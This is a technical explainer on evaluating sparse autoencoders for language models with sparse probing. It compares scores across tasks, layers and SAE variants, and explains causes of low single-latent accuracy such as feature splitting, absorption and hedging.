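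Shuffling the decoder made no measurable difference to either version of sparse probing, as expected, since sparse probing doesn't use the decoder. The score on RAVEL, which does use the decoder, fell from 69.7% to 29.0%. A high top-1 or top-5 score is evidence about when latents fire, but it doesn't show that adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations would have the effect its firing pattern suggests.

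### SAEs with one random part

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept one part of an SAE at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. The Frozen Decoder has fixed random decoder directions. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The Frozen Encoder has fixed random encoder weights and learns only its firing thresholds and its decoder.

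Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs and ordinary ones on 500 million tokens of web text, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and a width of 73,728 for the main experiments. The partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on SAEBench's sparse probing, against 0.72 for the fully trained ones. They also came close on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and on how well a language model could describe their latents (0.87 against 0.90), and they scored slightly higher on causal editing, measured with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned a meaningful set of features.

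Their abstract doesn't specify k or break down the 0.69 by type of baseline, but both matter. The figures look like top-1 scores, since the public Gemma Scope SAE of similar width gets 72.2% at k = 1 and 85.2% at k = 5. A probe uses only the encoder's output, and two of the three baselines have a fully trainable encoder, so their latents can learn to fire on useful patterns even though their decoder directions are random. For sparse probing, only the Frozen Encoder resembles Chanin's random SAE.

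The limit on the Soft-Frozen Decoder also leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues instead suggest that ordinary SAEs may themselves stay near their random starting directions and reduce the loss through small adjustments that barely change what the latents mean.

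These results support their conclusion about decoder directions, since an SAE can do well on sparse probing without learning those directions freely. They are weaker evidence that trained latents fire no more meaningfully than random ones. Chanin's fully random SAE scored 11.4 points lower than the trained one at k = 5, and its RAVEL score fell sharply, whereas the partly random SAEs scored no lower on causal editing. Training the other parts of those SAEs seems to have made up for much of the randomness.

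### Reporting a score as a share of what was possible

Accuracy is easier to interpret when it comes with a ceiling. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, evaluated an SAE design that lets more latents fire on complex texts than on simple ones, and reported sparse probing as three ratios:

- **SAE full / model full** compares a probe on all the latents with a probe on the whole activation. It estimates how much usable information survives the encoder.
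- **SAE top-k / model top-k** compares the k chosen latents with the same number of units from the language model itself. A value above 1 means that the SAE concentrates the concepts better than the model's own coordinates do.
- **SAE top-k / SAE full** estimates how much of the SAE's information about a label is in its k chosen latents.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, their SAE scored about 0.997 on the first ratio, above 1 on the second for every k they tested, and about 0.82 on the third at k = 1. The product of the first and third is also about 0.82, so one latent achieved roughly 82% of the accuracy of a probe on the model's whole activation. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, scored slightly above 1 on the first ratio. Yao and colleagues suggest that it may have reorganised the features or removed noise. Applying a nonlinear function before averaging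 could also contribute.

The third ratio can be misleading on its own because it rises when the full probe gets worse. An SAE that scores 78% at k = 1 and 95% with all its latents has a ratio of 0.82. One that loses a lot of information might score 72% and 80%, which are both lower but give a higher ratio of 0.90. The first ratio would show the loss, so the two should be read together.

None of the three ratios subtracts what a probe could achieve by guessing. If the full probe gets 94%, a coin flip has a ratio of 50/94, or 0.53, and every real result falls in the upper half of the scale. A small change fixes this:

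$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{a_k - a_0}{a_{\text{full}} - a_0}$$

Here $a_k$ is the top-k accuracy, $a_{\text{full}}$ is the full probe's accuracy, and $a_0$ is the floor, which could be the accuracy of guessing or of a random SAE with the same width and L0.

The ratio of an SAE's accuracy to a full probe's depends heavily on the floor subtracted from both scores. In Chanin's comparison, the trained Gemma Scope SAE scored 85.8% at k = 5. If a full probe scored 94% on the same tasks, the ratio with no floor would be 0.91. Subtracting 50% for guessing would lower it to 0.81, and subtracting the random SAE's 74.4% instead would lower it to 0.58.

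## How do scores differ from task to task?

The same SAE can score nearly 100% on one task and little better than guessing on another. The layer-12 SAE used as an example above averages 71.0% top-1 accuracy and 87.1% top-5 accuracy. Its top-1 accuracy on individual tasks ranges from 55.0% for one product category to 99.4% for Spanish, falling below 65% on 15 of the 35 tasks and exceeding 90% on only three. Its top-5 accuracy reaches 90% on 13 tasks but stays below 75% on Python, C and one product category.

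This is a Matryoshka SAE of width 32,768. Its developer set it to use 40 latents per token in training, so its L0 should be about 40.

### Scores by dataset

The table gives accuracies in percent for the layer-12 SAE. For comparison, it also gives the accuracies of a probe on one channel of the residual stream and a probe on the whole activation.

| Dataset | One channel | Top-1 | Top-5 | Whole activation | Lowest and highest top-1 task |
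|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human languages | 64.5 | 73.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 | French 58.5, Spanish 99.4 |
| Programming languages | 65.9 | 60.9 | 79.5 | 97.0 | HTML 55.7, Python 64.3 |
| News subjects | 69.4 | 80.0 | 88.6 | 95.3 | Science and technology 65.0, sport 92.6 |
| Professions | 66.7 | 72.4 | 85.9 | 95.2 | Journalist 55.8, filmmaker 94.1 |
| Product categories | 60.3 | 61.3 | 81.2 | 91.6 | 55.0, 65.2 |
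| Review sentiment | 67.1 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 98.3 | (one task) |

(The results list professions and news subjects by number, and the names here follow the datasets' standard numbering.)

A dataset that is easy for a probe on the whole activation can be hard for a probe on a single latent. The whole-activation probe scores 97.0% on programming languages, higher than on news, but the single-latent probe scores lower on programming languages than on any other dataset. The single-latent probe's gain over a 50% baseline is 23% of the whole-activation probe's gain on programming languages and 66% on news.

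The gain from using five latents is largest for human languages, where top-1 accuracy is only 73.2% but top-5 accuracy is within half a point of the whole-activation probe's. On programming languages, top-5 accuracy is still 17.5 points below the whole-activation probe's.

On programming languages, a single channel also beats a single latent, by 65.9% to 60.9%. Most of that difference comes from HTML, where the channel gets 78.0% and the latent 55.7%. On the other four languages, the channel averages 62.9% and the latent 62.2%. At k = 5 the SAE beats the channels on all six datasets, but at k = 1 its lead on product categories is only one point.

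### Differences within a dataset

Even similar tasks can need different numbers of latents. Spanish needs one latent to reach 99%, while English and French need two. German reaches 87.4% and Dutch 76.9% with two latents, but all five languages score at least 99.5% with five.

Programming languages vary even more:

| Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 61.3 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 95.5 |
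| HTML | 55.7 | 79.2 | 91.9 | 99.3 |
| Java | 62.5 | 61.8 | 76.4 | 96.4 |
| PHP | 60.5 | 60.8 | 92.6 | 95.4 |
| Python | 64.3 | 64.2 | 65.4 | 98.5 |

Python has the highest score at k = 1 and the lowest at k = 5. Four more latents raise its score by only about one point, even though a probe on the whole activation reaches 98.5%. PHP barely improves with a second latent, then gains nearly 32 points from the next three. The dataset's average at k = 5 is 79.5%, which isn't close to any language's score except perhaps Java's.

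Single latents identify filmmakers (94.1% accuracy), poets (89.9%) and attorneys (88.2%) fairly well. They do much worse on accountants (56.2%) and journalists (55.8%), although the whole-activation probe gets at least 95% on both. Accuracy on dentists rises from 79.1% with one latent to 98.0% with two. With five latents, accuracy reaches 84.7% on journalists but only 75.5% on accountants.

Each test has 1,000 texts, so the standard error from sampling them is at most 1.6 percentage points. A two-point difference between professions could be noise, but a 30-point difference almost certainly isn't. The standard error doesn't include the effect of drawing different training texts, which could also change the latents that the ranking rule selects.

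### The same tasks at other layers

SAEBench also includes results for one SAE at layer 5 and one at layer 23 of the same language model. Both have the same width as the layer-12 SAE and the same training setting of 40 latents per token, but they come from a different release of Matryoshka SAEs, labelled "snap". Differences in score between these two SAEs probably reflect the layer, while differences from the layer-12 SAE could also reflect the training method.

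| Dataset | Layer 5, top-1 | Top-5 | Whole activation | Layer 23, top-1 | Top-5 | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human languages | 95.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Programming languages | 63.7 | 85.4 | 97.1 | 76.7 | 91.9 | 96.9 |
| News subjects | 78.1 | 88.0 | 94.5 | 82.6 | 89.3 | 94.9 |
| Professions | 70.6 | 84.2 | 94.4 | 77.9 | 89.4 | 94.9 |
| Product categories | 65.6 | 79.2 | 90.0 | 78.2 | 85.4 | 92.8 |
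| Review sentiment | 61.1 | 84.0 | 93.4 | 62.3 | 86.1 | 96.6 |
| SAEBench average | 72.0 | 86.1 | 94.8 | 79.1 | 90.1 | 95.7 |

From layer 5 to layer 23, average top-1 accuracy rises by 7.1 points, while the accuracy of a probe on the whole activation rises by less than one point. Most of the information is already available at layer 5, but single latents capture more of it at layer 23. Top-1 accuracy rises by about 13 points each for programming languages and product categories, but by only 1.2 points for sentiment.

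Some tasks that looked hard at layer 12 are easy at other layers. French scores 99.6% at layer 5 and 99.8% at layer 23, compared with 58.5% at layer 12. One latent identifies Python with 91.2% accuracy at layer 23, but with less than 65% at layers 5 and 12. Journalists are easiest to identify at layer 5, where one latent reaches 83.1%, and poets are easiest at layer 12. A low score from one SAE therefore doesn't show that French or Python is a hard concept for SAEs in general.

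At layer 23, the SAE scores 99.5% on language, less than three points above a probe on one channel, which averages 96.8% and gets 100% on Dutch. On news subjects at the same layer, the SAE scores 82.6% and one channel scores 66.1%. Though lower, the news score is better evidence that the SAE has separated out something the individual channels hadn't.

### Sentiment in detail

SAEBench's Amazon sentiment task takes its labels from customers' star ratings, counting one star as negative and five as positive. It leaves out reviews with two, three or four stars, which removes many mixed opinions and makes the task easier than judging the sentiment of an arbitrary review. The labels can still be imperfect, since a customer might like a product but give it one star because it arrived late.

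| SAE | One channel | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | All latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 84.0 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| Layer 12 | 67.1 | 75.3 | 81.6 | 90.0 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| Layer 23 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 66.7 | 86.1 | 95.4 | 96.6 |

At layer 12, the one-latent probe misclassifies 247 of the 1,000 test reviews. Using two latents reduces this to 184, and using five reduces it to 100. A probe on all 32,768 latents makes 27 mistakes. A probe on the whole activation makes about 17, so the five-latent probe makes almost six times as many.

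Single latents do worse at the other two layers, where a single channel beats them. Adding a second latent helps little at either layer, but going from two to five adds about 20 points. At least one latent useful for sentiment must therefore rank below second under SAEBench's rule. Five SAE latents beat five channels by 8.7 to 13.4 points at all three layers.

A probe on the whole activation beats the five-latent probe by 8.3 to 10.5 points across the three layers. Most of that gap comes from restricting the probe to five latents, because a probe on all the latents trails the whole activation by less than two points. The SAEs keep most of the information about sentiment, but either spread it over more than five latents or hold it in latents that the ranking rule doesn't put in its top five.

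Results on other sentiment datasets use different probes, so they are only loosely comparable. On the movie-review task in the sae-probes version, a probe using one latent from an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (described below) classifies 76.2% of reviews correctly, with an AUC of 0.815. With 16 latents, accuracy rises to 88.3% and AUC to 0.948. The top-1 accuracy is close to the 75.3% on Amazon reviews, but accuracy with 16 latents is slightly lower than with five latents on Amazon reviews.

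*ProbeSAE* (Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, 2026) tested SAEs on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labeled by their emoticons. It compared a probe on an SAE's latents with one on the whole activation, and called the difference in performance the concept faithfulness gap. The latent probe can use every latent, so its scores correspond to the "all latents" column above rather than to top-1 or top-5 accuracy.

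On a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the latent probe had an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.823 for the whole activation. On a Llama Scope SAE at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.712 and 0.888, a gap of 0.176 compared with 0.033 for Gemma. Much of the sentiment information in Llama was hard to recover even from all 32,768 latents, so a low score on a few latents wouldn't just mean that sentiment was spread across many.

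Tweets also seem to be harder to classify than Amazon reviews. The whole-activation probe for Gemma ranks a random negative tweet above a random positive one about 18% of the time, while the corresponding probe at layer 23 misclassifies less than 4% of Amazon reviews. These are different measures at slightly different layers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of texts affects scores a great deal, even when two tasks nominally test the same concept.

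### The range of difficulty in the 113-task set

One published set of sae-probes results covers an experimental SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, not the number on each token. Its L0 is 142.6, but the scores below are for a "denoised" version, whose L0 may differ.

Top-1 accuracy averages 73.8% across 35 of the 113 tasks, with seven tasks above 90% and eight below 60%. The table shows some of the easiest and hardest tasks and several in between. The L1-penalised probes use either one latent or 16, so none of these scores is a top-5 accuracy.

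| Task | Accuracy, k = 1 | AUC, k = 1 | Accuracy, k = 16 | AUC, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about how often something happens | 97.0 | 0.978 | 100.0 | 1.000 |
| Place in Italy | 95.9 | 0.982 | 97.8 | 0.998 |
| Fake news | 93.1 | 0.955 | 99.1 | 0.999 |
| Clickbait | 91.7 | 0.954 | 96.8 | 0.992 |
| Place in California | 86.9 | 0.895 | 87.9 | 0.949 |
| Human or GPT-3 text | 77.8 | 0.820 | 77.9 | 0.867 |
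| Movie-review sentiment | 76.2 | 0.815 | 88.3 | 0.948 |
| One sentence follows from another | 72.3 | 0.776 | 75.4 | 0.825 |
| Offensive language | 69.9 | 0.704 | 72.6 | 0.780 |
| Technology news | 56.1 | 0.577 | 77.4 | 0.863 |
| Hate speech | 57.3 | 0.583 | 58.7 | 0.629 |
| Place in Brooklyn | 52.3 | 0.532 | 54.4 | 0.556 |

One latent identifies fake news with 93.1% accuracy, but it may be detecting the articles' style or source rather than falsehood.

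News subjects score lower here than in SAEBench's default version. Politics, technology and entertainment average 62.6% at k = 1, compared with 80.0% for the four AG News subjects on the Matryoshka SAE at the same layer. The two sets of results use different texts, probes and SAEs, so we can't say which difference lowers the score.

Hate speech stays difficult to detect even with 16 latents, which raise the AUC from 0.583 to only 0.629. These results don't include a probe on the whole activation, so the cause could be the SAE, the language model or inconsistent labels. Other toxic language can be easier to detect. Malandri and colleagues also tested ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a probe on all the latents had an AUC of 0.813, slightly above the 0.806 of a probe on the whole activation. At layer 17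 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe on the latents had the lower AUC, at 0.830 against 0.913.

The Brooklyn result is little better than guessing at either k. With 16 latents, the probe's AUC was 0.675 on the validation texts but fell to 0.556 on the test texts. The extra latents seem to have helped mainly by fitting accidental patterns.

Accuracy and AUC can also lead to different conclusions about the same probe. In the task of telling human writing from GPT-3's, adding 15 latents barely changes the accuracy but raises the AUC from 0.820 to 0.867.

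Some tasks have very small test sets. The accuracies for California, Texas and Florida are all 86/99, which implies a test set of 99 texts or a multiple of that. With 99 texts, the standard error is about 3.4 points. On Florida, accuracy drops from 86.9% with one latent to 83.8% with 16, a difference of three texts, while AUC rises from 0.877 to 0.913.

One latent can also serve several tasks. The ranking rule picks latent 5230 for four tasks, and it scores 86.9% on places in California, 82.4% on the Los Angeles time zone, 65.3% on New York's and 63.8% on Chicago's. The latent most likely responds to California or something closely related. If so, the New York and Chicago probes partly work by ruling out Californian places. The rule also picks a single latent for all three tasks on whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, with top-1 scores of 72.3%,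 59.2% and 62.5%.

### Two SAEs with similar averages

Published scores often leave out differences between tasks. Neuronpedia's results page for a Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of about 80, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, gives average accuracies of 76% at k = 1 and 88% at k = 5, but no scores for individual datasets. Another SAE could have the same averages but do well on quite different tasks.

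The Matryoshka SAEs at layers 12 and 5 have similar average top-1 accuracies, 71.0% and 72.0% respectively, but their scores on individual datasets are often far apart. In the table, each dataset's contribution is the difference between the two SAEs' scores multiplied by the dataset's weight in SAEBench's average.

| Dataset | Layer 12, top-1 | Layer 5, top-1 | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
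|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human languages | 73.2 | 95.8 | +22.6 | 1/8 | +2.8 |
| Product categories | 61.3 | 65.6 | +4.3 | 1/8 | +0.5 |
| Programming languages | 60.9 | 63.7 | +2.8 | 1/8 | +0.4 |
| News subjects | 80.0 | 78.1 | −1.9 | 1/8 | −0.2 |
| Professions | 72.4 | 70.6 | −1.8 | 3/8 | −0.7 |
| Review sentiment | 75.3 | 61.1 | −14.2 | 1/8 | −1.8 |
| SAEBench average | 71.0 | 72.0 | +1.0 | | +1.0 |

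The layer-5 SAE has a large lead on human languages, but its poor result on sentiment mostly offsets it. The two SAEs have similar average scores on the professions, but the layer-5 SAE scores 30.2 points lower on poets and 27.3 points higher on journalists. The SAEs differ by more than ten points on 13 of the 35 tasks.

The size of the gap also depends on the weight given to each task. If every task counted equally, the layer-5 SAE would lead by 2.9 points instead of 1.0.

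At k = 5, the order reverses, and the layer-12 SAE has the higher average, 87.1% to 86.1%. Both SAEs now identify human languages almost perfectly, so the layer-5 SAE loses its biggest advantage. The layer-5 SAE is still six points behind on sentiment but leads by nearly six on programming languages. Someone choosing between them would do better to look up the task they care about than to rely on either average.

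## Why does one latent capture some concepts and not others?

A low top-1 score has several possible causes. The SAE may have spread the concept over several latents or blended it with other concepts. The language model may represent the concept poorly. The labels and the averaging step may also hide a latent that works well. Researchers have demonstrated some of these causes directly, but mostly on spelling tasks and toy models rather than the benchmark's tasks.

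### Splitting

In what researchers call feature splitting, an SAE may learn several narrow latents instead of one general latent. For example, it may have latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics as a whole.

Suppose $m$ latents divide a concept equally. Each fires on a different $1/m$ of the positive texts, and none fires on a negative text. A probe that reads $k$ of them can answer "yes" whenever one fires, so it finds $k/m$ of the positives, or all of them once $k$ reaches $m$. It has no false alarms, so the earlier formula for accuracy on a balanced task becomes

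$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\min(k, m)}{2m}$$

| Latents sharing the concept | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| 50 | 51% | 52% | 55% |

Five latents that identify a concept perfectly between them therefore score only 60% at top-1.

In practice, latents rarely cover equal shares of the positives. If the chosen latent covers a share $s$, top-1 accuracy is $1/2 + s/2$. If the probe adds latents in order of share, largest first, each one adds less accuracy than the one before. In the PHP scores at layer 12, however, nearly all of the gain comes after the second latent. Splitting could produce that pattern only if the ranking rule put the latents in the wrong order.

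The formula also assumes that each positive text activates only one of the latents. This is realistic for single words but less so for long texts. An article about mathematics may mention both algebra and geometry, in which case either latent would identify it.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a clear case of splitting in a task with exact labels, identifying a word's first letter. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L". A probe for the letter L improved sharply when it used two latents instead of one, while a probe for N hardly changed.

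Chanin and colleagues count a latent as a split if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03, and SAEBench adopts their rule. They chose the threshold by inspecting cases like L, where the rise was between 0.05 and 0.1. The rule is a reasonable screen, but a rise in F1 doesn't prove that two latents divide one concept, because the extra latent could detect something else that happens to predict the label.

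Splitting lowers top-1 accuracy, but Chanin and colleagues don't regard it as necessarily harmful, because a researcher can easily recognise separate latents for lowercase and capital L.

### Absorption

Absorption also leaves gaps in a general latent, but they are harder to predict. In the earlier example, a latent for words that start with S does not activate on "short" because a latent for "short" activates instead.

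A sparse autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by adding one latent's direction to another's. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", and let the activation for "short" be $f_1 + f_2$. With one latent for each direction, both fire at 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" latent's direction becomes $f_1 + f_2$, that latent can reconstruct the activation alone by firing at 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty.

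Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption $\delta$ from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The two latents' expected contribution to the penalty, before multiplying by its strength $\lambda$, is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{parent}}$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{\text{parent}}$ is the probability that only the general one is. If the general feature occurs on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one, the total is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with complete absorption.

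The proof allows the absorbing latent's direction to grow longer than 1, but SAE developers usually fix the length. The argument still works with a fixed length, because the "short" latent would have to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1 and the total would be about 0.27, which is less than 0.30.

Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE with four latents on artificial activations generated from four features, and it behaved as the proof predicts. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. When they also varied the strength of the general feature, its latent sometimes still fired in these cases, but weakly, at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in one example. A probe could still use this weak value if the latent is 0 on negative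 texts.

"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. The paper trained an ordinary probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then compared each probe with the SAE latent whose encoder direction matched it best. (Choosing the latent by top-1 sparse probing gave similar results.) No Gemma Scope SAE did as well as the ordinary probes.

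In one layer-3 SAE, the best latent for detecting words that start with S, latent 6510, had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of these words in a sample prompt but not on "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. Latent 1085 is about a fifth as aligned with the S probe's direction as latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

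Chanin and colleagues showed that the model relied on that contribution by setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. It fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. When they first removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the S probe, zeroing the latent had almost no effect.

Their measure counts a word as a case of absorption if the ordinary probe identifies its first letter, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, since the measure leaves out cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent still fires weakly. The measure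 also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so changing the activation at the word has little effect.

If a latent misses a share $a$ of the positives and never fires on a negative, its top-1 accuracy on a balanced task is $1 - a/2$. Missing 5% of the positives lowers accuracy only to 97.5%, but missing 40% lowers it to 80%. Adding four more latents to the probe may not help much, because each absorbing latent may cover only a single word. By contrast, a concept split across five latents would reach 100% at top-5.

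Absorption should do less damage when the test averages over a long text, since a general latent that doesn't fire on one word can still fire on others. The experiments covered only spelling, so absorption in latents for sentiment or professions is plausible but still conjecture.

### Hedging

An SAE with too few latents can't give every feature its own latent, so it merges features that tend to occur together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and attributes it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

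Consider an SAE with a single latent and a model with two perpendicular features, each of length 1. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of tokens, both features occur on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. The latent uses one direction, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, for both encoding and decoding. Its expected squared error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that represents feature 1 alone has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when $\theta$ is about $17°$, so training pushes the latent towards a mixture of 0.96 of feature 1 and 0.29 of feature 2. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for the same probabilities and also found the minimum at a mixture. Adding a sparsity penalty didn't move the minimum.

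Negatively correlated features also cause hedging. The latent then includes a negative component of the other feature, so it fires less strongly when both features are present.

The latent in the example would still identify feature 1 perfectly, because it fires only when feature 1 is present. Problems are more likely when feature 2 can also occur alone, since the latent may then respond weakly to it. Averaged over a long text, many weak responses to the wrong feature could look like a few strong responses to the right one. A latent in a real SAE may contain small amounts of many features, and Chanin and colleagues expect these to act as noise.

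One test for hedging in real SAEs was to add 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continue training both the original and the enlarged version on the same text. If an old latent contained part of a feature that later got its own latent, training should remove that part. Hedging was measured as how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, minus the shift expected along random directions. It was worst in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above zero at 65,536.

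In one case, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent fired on web page code that loads CSS files, which control a page's appearance. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages often use to link to CSS files. It had apparently been representing part of the CSS feature as well.

These experiments show that SAEs mix features, but not how much this lowers sparse probing scores. The paper offers only a suspicion that hedging is a main reason SAEs do worse than ordinary probes. Widening an SAE isn't a complete remedy, because absorption tends to increase as hedging decreases.

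### Labels that combine several features

A label that people find natural may not match any single feature of the model. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which the model might represent as two features, "is a capital L" and "is a lowercase L". If the two were equally common, an SAE with a perfect latent for each would score 75% at top-1 and 100% at top-2.

A concept split between two latents gives the same scores. In a split, the SAE divides something the model represents as one feature, whereas with a combined label, the person who wrote the label has joined two of the model's features. The 2024 study counts the L latents in Gemma-2-2B as a split, but they would look the same if the model had separate features for capital and lowercase letters. Sparse probing can't settle the question, because nobody knows which features the model really has.

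A label can also require two features. A latent for one of them fires on every positive text, but also on any negative text with that feature. If half of the negatives have that feature, top-1 accuracy is 75%. A probe that uses both latents can set its cutoff high enough that both must fire.

Chanin built tasks of both kinds from artificial activations, where the true features are known. One label was "feature 12 and feature 123, or else feature 1,037". Other tasks included features that were probably too rare for the SAE to learn, since it had 4,096 latents and the artificial model had 16,384 features. If so, the SAE has no latent for part of the label, and choosing different latents can't fully make up for it.

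It is unclear how many real labels are combinations, but product categories are likely candidates because shops create them for their own convenience. Amazon's "Industrial and Scientific" category, which Karvonen and colleagues use in another SAEBench test, could include safety gloves, laboratory glassware and 3D-printer filament. A language model is unlikely to represent all of these with one feature.

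### Brief cues and averaging

Averaging over a text favours concepts that are present throughout. A latent that fires at 10 on one token out of 100 has an average of 0.1, while one that fires at 1 on every token has an average of 1. The second latent would rank higher even if the first were a more reliable sign of the concept.

A probe can work well even when a latent's average activation is small. If the latent averages 0.1 on every positive text and 0 on every negative one, a low cutoff separates them perfectly. Separating them is harder when the latent also fires by mistake on negative texts.

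Suppose the latent fires at 10 on one token in each positive text, and at 5 on a random 2% of all other tokens. A 100-token text then has about two incorrect firings on average, which together add as much to the text's mean activation as the correct firing does in a positive text. The best cutoff on that mean would classify about 77% of texts correctly. A probe that used the latent's maximum activation instead would classify every text correctly, because only positive texts reach 10.

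The example is deliberately unfavorable to averaging. If some false alarms were as strong as the real cue, one of them would be enough to mislead a probe that read the largest value, while averaging would reduce its effect. Karvonen and colleagues found that averaging did slightly better overall, but they don't report the comparison by task, so averaging could still lower scores on tasks where the evidence is only a word or two.

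The dilution follows from simple arithmetic, but how much it affects any particular score is unknown. It would be weakest when identifying a text's language, where almost every word is evidence, and strongest when identifying a person's profession from a biography that mentions it once. Keeping only the first 128 tokens removes later cues altogether instead of diluting them.

### Concepts that the model represents weakly

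Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent some concepts poorly, based on a comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Pythia-160M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. SAEs for the two models showed similar trends in reconstruction but quite different ones on sparse probing and other tests that rely on labelled concepts. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the two models differ in other ways, including their training data.

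Comparing a trained network with an untrained one gives more direct evidence that the model matters. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. Probes on the residual stream scored 94% for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The SAEs for the random model did about as well as individual residual stream values, or worse, while those for the trained model did significantly better.

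Much of the information needed for the tasks was therefore available in the random network, but its SAEs couldn't concentrate that information in a few latents. It seems that a latent can capture a concept only if the model represents the concept in a form the SAE can isolate, such as a strong direction of its own.

The same distinction may explain why scores differ between layers. Karvonen and colleagues report that sparse probing scores rise at later layers for Gemma Scope SAEs on both Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Yet in the Matryoshka results above, most of the information was already available at layer 5. Later layers may combine scattered clues, such as individual words, into a single direction for the concept. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has established it for these tasks.

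### Noisy labels and other predictors

Wrong labels lower every probe's score. If a random fraction $n$ of the test labels are wrong, a probe whose true accuracy is $a$ will appear to have an accuracy of

$$a(1 - n) + (1 - a)n$$

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect latent would score 90%, and one with a true accuracy of 75% would score 70%. The probe on the whole activation helps to rule out label errors as the cause of a low score, because it can't predict random errors in the test labels. If it scores 98%, at most about 2% of the labels can be wrong at random, which is too few to explain a top-1 score of 60%.

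A latent can also score well by tracking a different property that predicts the label, as a latent for courtroom vocabulary might when the task is to identify attorneys. Suppose 90% of the nurses' biographies in a task use "she", and half of the others do. A latent that fired on "she" would identify nurses with 70% accuracy, which is close to many real top-1 scores.

SAEBench has a separate test that exploits this. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so that it learns gender as well as profession. They then measure how far removing a few gender-related latents corrects the classifier. This shows that probes pick up such correlations in deliberately biased data, but not how often they do so in the ordinary sparse probing tasks, where the correlations are weaker.

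A latent could help to identify a programming language by responding to something correlated with it. For example, files in one language may share a standard licence notice or come from similar projects.

### Language and sentiment

For language identification and sentiment, the published scores rule out some of these causes, though they can't prove which of the others are responsible.

Language is close to an ideal case for a single latent. Almost every word gives evidence of the language, so averaging the latent's activations over the text helps. The whole-activation probe makes almost no mistakes, so the labels must be clean and the model must preserve the information. The texts all come from the same parliament, so their subject matter reveals little about their language. Absorption could still keep a French latent from firing on some common words, but it would usually fire on enough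 of the other words to identify the language.

This fits the earlier explanation that the low top-1 score for French at layer 12 was an accident of how the latents were ranked. Splitting explains the scores poorly. If French were split evenly among six latents, top-1 accuracy would be 58.3%, almost exactly the actual score, but top-2 accuracy would be only 66.7%, compared with the actual 99.0%.

For sentiment, the whole-activation probe at layer 12 scores 98.3%, so neither a weak representation in the model nor random label errors can explain a top-1 score of about 75%. The SAE also keeps most of the information, so the drop in accuracy must come mainly from how the SAE distributes that information across latents or how the test selects and averages them.

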